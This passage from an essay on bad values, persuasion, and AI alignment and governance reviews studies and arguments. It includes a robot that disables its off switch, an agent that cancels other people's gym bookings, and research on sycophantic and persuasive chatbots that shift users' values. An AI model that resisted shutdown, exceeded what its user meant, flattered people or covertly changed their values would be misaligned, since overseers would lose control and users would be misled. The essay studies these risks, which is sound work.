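Students with non-vegetarian teachers cut back about as much as the others. The fall among students who did not see the film was only just statistically significant. Across both kinds of class, the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film had no detectable effect on this rise, so it may have changed what students bought without changing their views.

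Students' opinions about eating meat were only loosely connected to what they bought. After the classes, students who called eating meat unethical bought it in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for those who didn't. The change in purchases may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study at another college, where economics students learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from 58% to 54%, but returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year.

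The researchers chose this topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans ought to eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement gives them a standard for judging the change an improvement, which most research on changing people's minds lacks. But anyone who rejects the philosophers' view will see only successful persuasion. Students discussed both sides in class but read only one, and a one-sided article and an upsetting film could presumably also persuade people to support a bad cause. Deciding whether the students were right to change requires assessing the arguments about animals, since the receipts show only that they did change.

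### Talking with people who disagree

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, expose people to more than one side of an issue. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to question experts and talk in moderated small groups, and then survey them again. In 2019, the deliberative poll America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. The organisers also surveyed a control group that did not attend.

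Before the weekend, about 80% of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, about 40% did. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some of their own side's proposals, such as a $15 federal minimum wage. Democrats and Republicans also felt less hostile to each other.

The control group makes it likely that the event caused these changes, but it doesn't show that the new opinions were better. People who disagree about immigration will also disagree about whether the Republicans' opinion improved. Moving towards the centre isn't an improvement in itself. If slaveholders and abolitionists had spent a weekend together in 1850 and met halfway, the abolitionists' opinions would have got worse. Some participants may also have changed their minds about facts, such as how a higher minimum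 wage would affect jobs, without changing their values.

It would be more encouraging if participants had changed their minds because they learned how a policy affected people they had not considered. This is more likely when those people take part, but the organisers invited only registered voters, which excluded undocumented immigrants.

### Training attention to one's own mind

The remedies so far rely on other people or on new information. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people could also learn to observe their own minds better. His title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a task fail to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. Morris thinks people may miss some of their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere. If so, they could become aware of these processes by learning where to direct their attention. He doesn't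 expect any amount of practice to reveal how the brain calculates distance, for example, but he thinks people might learn to notice what sways their judgements of others.

Many therapists and meditation teachers already assume that this is possible, and their clients often report greater self-awareness. Morris does not consider these reports good evidence, because the clients could be mistaken or confabulating. He finds some indirect support in experiments:

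- Hahn and colleagues asked people to pay attention to their spontaneous reactions to different groups. They could then predict their own results on a test of hidden attitudes, though such tests are inconsistent, and they became readier to admit that they were biased.
- Petitmengin and colleagues found that people were less prone to choice blindness after an interviewer had helped them describe their experience in detail. Such interviews are laborious, and can take half an hour to cover a single moment.

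In both findings, people may only have become better at working out what must have influenced them, rather than observing processes they had previously missed. Morris says that researchers have hardly tested his proposal directly, and suggests that they train people in a kind of meditation that has nothing to do with housing, then ask them to choose between homes and report how much each attribute mattered. If the training improved these reports more than it improved observers' estimates of another person's priorities, better guesswork would be an unlikely explanation. Untrained people already describe such choices quite accurately, though, so a subject they describe less accurately would be a better test.

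If the training worked, people would know better what moves them, and sometimes that would be enough for them to see that a value is bad. A landlord who believes he judges tenants by their references might notice that he warms to white applicants before reading their references, and be ashamed. Another landlord might notice the same thing and see nothing wrong with it. Morris points out that people tend to flinch from unpleasant discoveries about themselves, and suggests that training should help them face these discoveries with equanimity or compassion. This might make it easier for the second landlord to admit his prejudice, but it might also make him more comfortable with it.

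## What follows for the design and government of powerful tools?

A landlord who is comfortable with his prejudice might turn away a few dozen black tenants in a lifetime. If he sells software that screens applicants for every landlord in the city, the same prejudice could keep thousands of people out of a home, because the software applies it to many more applicants.

Weak tools limit the harm that people with bad aims can do. Persecuting a minority has usually taken years of effort and the help of soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse. Schneier and Raghavan argue that AI mainly changes how quickly people can get what they want and how few others have to agree first.

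Better tools also shift the main source of bad outcomes from poor execution to bad aims. Suppose that 90 of every 100 projects have sound aims, and that people carry out 60% of all projects well. Then 54 sound projects succeed, 36 fail through poor execution, and 6 projects with bad aims succeed. With a tool that carried out 99% of projects well, about 89 sound projects would succeed, 1 would fail, and 10 projects with bad aims would succeed. People would be much better off overall, but bad aims would account for about nine in ten of the bad outcomes, up from one in seven. This comparison counts every outcome equally, although a strong tool could also make each bad aim do more damage.

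### How AI writers read the Midas legend

People who write about AI usually treat Midas's wish as an execution failure. They are mainly interested in the specification problem, the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what one wants.

In Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of a robot that brilliantly pursues "the wrong objective". His remedy doesn't change Midas's aim, even though the warning sounds like it describes an aim failure. He says a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure, pointed out that his food and relatives would turn to gold too, and offered him a magic word to turn only the objects he chose into gold.

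Russell wants robots to learn what people care about by watching them. The robot starts uncertain about what a person wants, and treats her words and actions as evidence. If she has coffee every morning, it learns to make her coffee. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch suggests that its plan is bad. Russell and his colleagues showed that a robot with a fixed objective would disable the switch instead.

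This approach doesn't require people to know what they want, so it could help with poor self-knowledge as well as bad wording. But it doesn't help with bad values. A robot that watched the landlord choose tenants would learn that he prefers white applicants, and the better it learned this, the more efficiently it would discriminate.

Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient", which measures how far an AI agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In one of their examples, an agent gets someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The agent would score badly if the user had not meant this, but perfectly if the user had wanted those people thrown out, even though they would lose their places either way. Schneier and Raghavan call the Midas legend a story about greed as well as language, but their coefficient measures only the problem with language.

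In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The device blows up the building and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it "shares all your judgment criteria". But such a genie is safe only for the person making the wish, and one that shared all of Himmler's criteria would have been terrible for everyone else. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to address this problem by improving on people's present criteria.

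### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) also begins with Midas, and describes his wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. It then proves under what conditions an incomplete objective is certain to do harm.

In this model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility, U, measures how much they like the state of the world, and it rises with every feature. The machine raises its objective as far as it can, and because resources are scarce, it eventually has to lower some features to raise others.

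Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The formulas are:

U = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The second formula represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Suppose no feature can fall below zero and the designer tells the machine to maximise only A + B. For a site that starts with high diversity and well-being, the formulas give these results.

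| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Machine's objective (A + B) | Designer's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The machine helps the designer at first, then cancels out the improvement, and finally leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

The theorem shows that a machine like this can drive the person's utility down to any level, however low, under two conditions:

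- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each feature brings less and less benefit, relative to its cost, as the machine adds more of it.
- At least one feature that the objective leaves out can fall far enough. In the table, the damage stops when C and D reach zero.

Under these conditions, the guarantee holds no matter which features the designer leaves out or how the machine works. Without the first condition, it disappears. For example, if a unit of revenue always made up for a lost unit of well-being, and the two always took the same resources to produce, the machine could trade well-being for revenue forever without making the designer worse off.

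The theorem doesn't address bad aims, because it takes the person's utility as given. Suppose another designer cares only about advertising revenue. An instruction to maximise A leaves out nothing he cares about, so the theorem doesn't apply. The machine raises A to 10 and the other features fall to zero, but this isn't a failure in the model, because his utility is as high as it can be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either that the person keep revising the objective or that the machine hold constant every feature the objective leaves out. Revision would do little for people the second designer doesn't care about, since he would see no reason to revise the objective. A general limit on how much a machine may change the world would protect them better, because it wouldn't depend on his values. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such limits to be hard to build, and a machine that changes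 little would leave existing wrongs in place.

### Getting what one wants at other people's expense

Grace (2020) writes in *Misalignment and misuse* that AI may give people what they want at the expense of things they don't care about or own. In her example, Bob can buy an AI system that would make his business thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years if companies keep buying them. He buys one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite expecting a climate catastrophe. The systems eventually use all the universe's resources to keep businesses like Bob's nominally successful, which makes the future worthless.

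Grace argues that this disaster doesn't fit the usual categories of misuse (the people involved wanted the outcome), misalignment (the AI wanted it) and accident (nobody in power wanted it). It required both Bob's choice and the AI's strange goals, and lawmakers were arguably wrong to leave the decision to him.

Bob's plan works as he hoped. His aim of running a thriving business is respectable in itself, but he gives far too little weight to the people who will live after him. Grace stipulates that Bob prefers his business to a good future for everyone. But even a better man might buy the system if his competitors were going to buy it whatever he did. In that case better values would not be enough, and businesses would need a law that applied to all of them.

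### What a tool could serve

Designers who don't want a tool to simply obey people like Bob have to decide what else it should serve. The philosopher Iason Gabriel compared several possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The table applies five of them to an AI assistant that manages the diary of a father who works late every night.

| What the assistant serves | What it might do | Whose errors it inherits |
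|---|---|---|
| His instructions | Fill his evenings with client dinners, as he asked | His own, both in wording the request and in choosing the aim |
| His revealed preferences (what his choices suggest he wants) | Notice that he always accepts work calls, and arrange more of them | His own habits and compulsions |
| His informed preferences | Estimate what he would want if he knew how his children will remember him | Those of whoever imagines the better-informed father |
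| His well-being | Decline the dinners, because he would probably be happier at home | Those of whoever defines and measures well-being |
| Shared moral norms | Arrange the dinners, but refuse to help him lie to his wife about them | His society's |

Neither revealed nor informed preferences are a reliable guide for everyone. An assistant that served revealed preferences, meaning what people actually choose, would keep supplying an addict with a drug he wished he didn't want. One that served informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, could warn a renter about the motorway beside a flat. But it might have to guess what someone would want when a choice, such as having a child, changes what that person cares about.

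An assistant that measured well-being by how satisfied people say they are would overlook those who have learned to expect little, as Sen warned. Designers could avoid this by using a list of goods such as health and education, but they would have to choose the right goods.

Shared norms protect other people better than the alternatives do, but an assistant built on the norms of Missouri in 1840 would have helped Jim's owner find him. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that people who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. For example, two people who both care about their community may disagree about a factory that provides jobs but pollutes the environment. Tzeng and Dignum say that combining different people's values is therefore a moral and political problem, not just a technical one.

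They also want AI systems to adapt as values change, for example by giving more weight to the environment as the public comes to care about it. An adaptable system in Missouri could have improved after abolition, but it would have adapted just as readily if public opinion had gotten worse.

### The case for deferring to users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. They say an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower that person, even if it means well.

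There are other reasons to defer to users. People choosing homes described their own priorities more accurately than well-informed observers did, so an outsider who overrides someone's choice may have a worse understanding of what that person wants. Designers also have no authoritative way to check which values are right. Users who make different mistakes can notice one another's, but if a company builds a single mistake into an assistant that a billion people use, fewer people will be in a position to notice it. Paternalism can also be disrespectful. An assistant whose designers assumed that nobody could sensibly choose seclusion would give bad advice to the women in Delhi whom Narayan describes.

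The main argument against deference is that it passes on users' bad values unchanged, often at the expense of people who never agreed to it. Sharma and colleagues accept this in practice. They excluded conversations with malicious users from their research because they think an AI should not help with harmful aims. Deciding which aims are harmful requires a judgement about users' values, so even defenders of deference rely on one. The usual test is whether an aim harms others. That rules out helping the landlord to discriminate, but it is harder to apply to the father, because his late evenings are bad for his children too.

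An assistant could give people information and ask questions instead of obeying or overruling them. It might remind the father about his daughter's school play and ask whether he still wants the client dinner. This is sensible if he has forgotten. But questions can also steer people, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that talking with an AI can change the judgements that a deferential tool is supposed to follow.

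### How tools affect people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Anthropic, used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users risked distorting their value judgements by handing them over to Claude. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which users handed over their judgements systematically.

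Users in moderate and severe cases typically asked for verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or a partner was manipulative, and rarely disagreed with the answers. Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted, but they could detect such distortion only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with the potential for distortion got more favourable ratings than usual.

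"Distortion" here means a departure from the user's own values, whatever those are. Pressuring someone into giving up a prejudice might therefore count as distortion by Claude, while helping them act on it might not, unless they were openly malicious.

*AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study of whether an AI can describe people's values better than they can. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' contacts, chatted with an AI called Day, most of them for several weeks. They also completed a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed them two unlabelled charts, one based on their questionnaire and the other on an AI's reading of their chats. Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart. One of the five had misread some questions, and another thought she had chosen the middle answers too often because Koreans tend to.

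These are good reasons, and the participants did not know which chart was the AI's. But some also changed their minds for worse reasons. One man had rated the importance of his country's security to him as 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the AI's explanation, he decided that it was right. He may have learned something about himself, or, like many participants in the choice-blindness studies, he may have inferred his values from a convincing document. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the same interviews, interprets such cases as people trusting a machine too readily.

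Flattery is a more obvious danger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who used the flattering one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

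*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers gave 1,500 people choices about matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had used the AI than if they had not. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. A more flattering version of the AI narrowed the gap less, and people found it less useful.

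The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a non-flattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a flattering AI with no AI. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in an investment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things, from agreeing with false statements to supporting a user's politics. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more accurate on questions with a right answer, but on questions about values, it isn't necessarily an improvement when people's views move closer together.

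AI can also be used to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted opinions about British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI also increased charitable donations by over three times as much as talking to professional fundraisers did.

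The number of factual claims persuaders made predicted their persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at telling which claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Designers could therefore make AI less persuasive by slowing it down, though users would also get less useful information. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

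In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to values than opinions about policy are. They asked 53 people how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts that a participant had rated above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness about acts rated below it. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for, and the change was still there two weeks later.

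This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but in a better test the chatbot would also have pushed some ratings away from the middle. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But they don't report asking participants whether they had noticed it.

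If an AI can change what people want, their approval is a poor test of whether it serves them well. A company that trains an assistant to please its users could end up with one that satisfies the desires they already had or one that changes their desires to fit what it offers, and its satisfaction scores would look the same in both cases.

### Reversible decisions and delay

Governments can't assume that users, designers or their own officials have good values, so one precaution is to avoid making choices permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, in which a single set of values controls the future for so long that nobody can correct it. When a tyrant dies, successors often change course, but AI systems could go on enforcing the tyrant's aims indefinitely.

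Keeping decisions reversible has drawbacks. It makes planning harder, and some good decisions, such as the abolition of slavery, ought to be hard to undo. A decision may also be legally reversible but hard to reverse in practice. For example, a hospital that lets an AI make every diagnosis can't easily go back to using doctors once its doctors have lost the skill. And nobody will use their right to switch off an AI if it has changed the minds of the people who might have objected to it.

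Delay is worth more if people learn something while they wait. Suppose a government is considering a permanent rule about what AI systems should aim for. It has a 70% chance of being a good rule, worth 100 points, and a 30% chance of being a bad one, worth −100. On average, adopting it now is worth 70 − 30 = 40 points. A ten-year trial would cost 10 points but give people some chance, d, of recognising a bad rule and dropping it. The value of holding the trial first is then:

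70 − 30 × (1 − d) − 10 = 30 + 30d

This is more than 40 only if d is greater than one third. People would probably notice a rule that caused obvious disasters. But if the rule achieved a bad aim smoothly, and they judged it by that aim, d could be close to zero and the delay would achieve nothing. The calculation also assumes that they would never drop a good rule by mistake.

Delay also prolongs existing wrongs. In 1792 the British House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but Parliament did not abolish it until 1807, and British ships continued to carry people into slavery during those years.

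### Dispersed power and public input

Dividing power among many companies, states and voters makes it harder for one person or group with bad values to decide everything. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could instead concentrate influence among those who can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems argue for.

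However, dispersing a dangerous tool gives more people the chance to misuse it. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Dispersing power also doesn't help when everyone ignores the same victims, as in a world of business owners like Bob.

Vetoes divide power, and they too can protect bad values. The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that clause until then. South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protecting the trade, and enslaved people had no veto. A veto is easier to defend when it belongs to those who would suffer from a decision, but future generations and farm animals cannot use one.

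Governments and companies could also ask the public what rules AI should follow. Schneier and Raghavan argue that people can have a view about AI without understanding the technology, just as they can have a view about drug prices without understanding molecular biology. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules.

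Asking the public to help write a chatbot's rules makes them less dependent on one company's values, though it takes time and money. In one such exercise, the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. This avoided imposing one side's view, but somebody still had to decide how the chatbot would handle such questions. Public input also reflects any prejudices the public has.

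### A long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, and then take time to work out what kind of future would be best. He and MacAskill call this period the long reflection, and it might last for centuries. People would go on with their lives, but would avoid irreversible choices about the long-term future, such as handing control of it to machines with fixed goals.

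A few centuries of reflection would be short compared with how long civilisation might last, so even a small improvement in humanity's final aims could be worth the wait. But people would have to give up or postpone some great benefits, and those alive today would never see some of them. Somebody would also have to stop impatient companies and countries from going ahead. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take something like a world government, which might not want to give up its power when the reflection was over.

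A long reflection could also prolong whatever people are doing wrong now. Williams thinks killing pigs for food may be a moral catastrophe. If it is, 300 years of reflection with no change to farming would be a disaster for pigs. Defenders can reply that only permanent choices have to wait, so a country could ban factory farming at once and lift the ban later if people changed their minds. But people will not ban a practice that they don't yet recognise as wrong.

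The case for a long reflection depends on whether reflecting for longer improves people's values. More time would probably help them discover facts, such as how much pigs suffer, and notice inconsistencies in their opinions, but it might not bring them to agree. If they still disagreed after several centuries, someone would have to decide whether to keep waiting.
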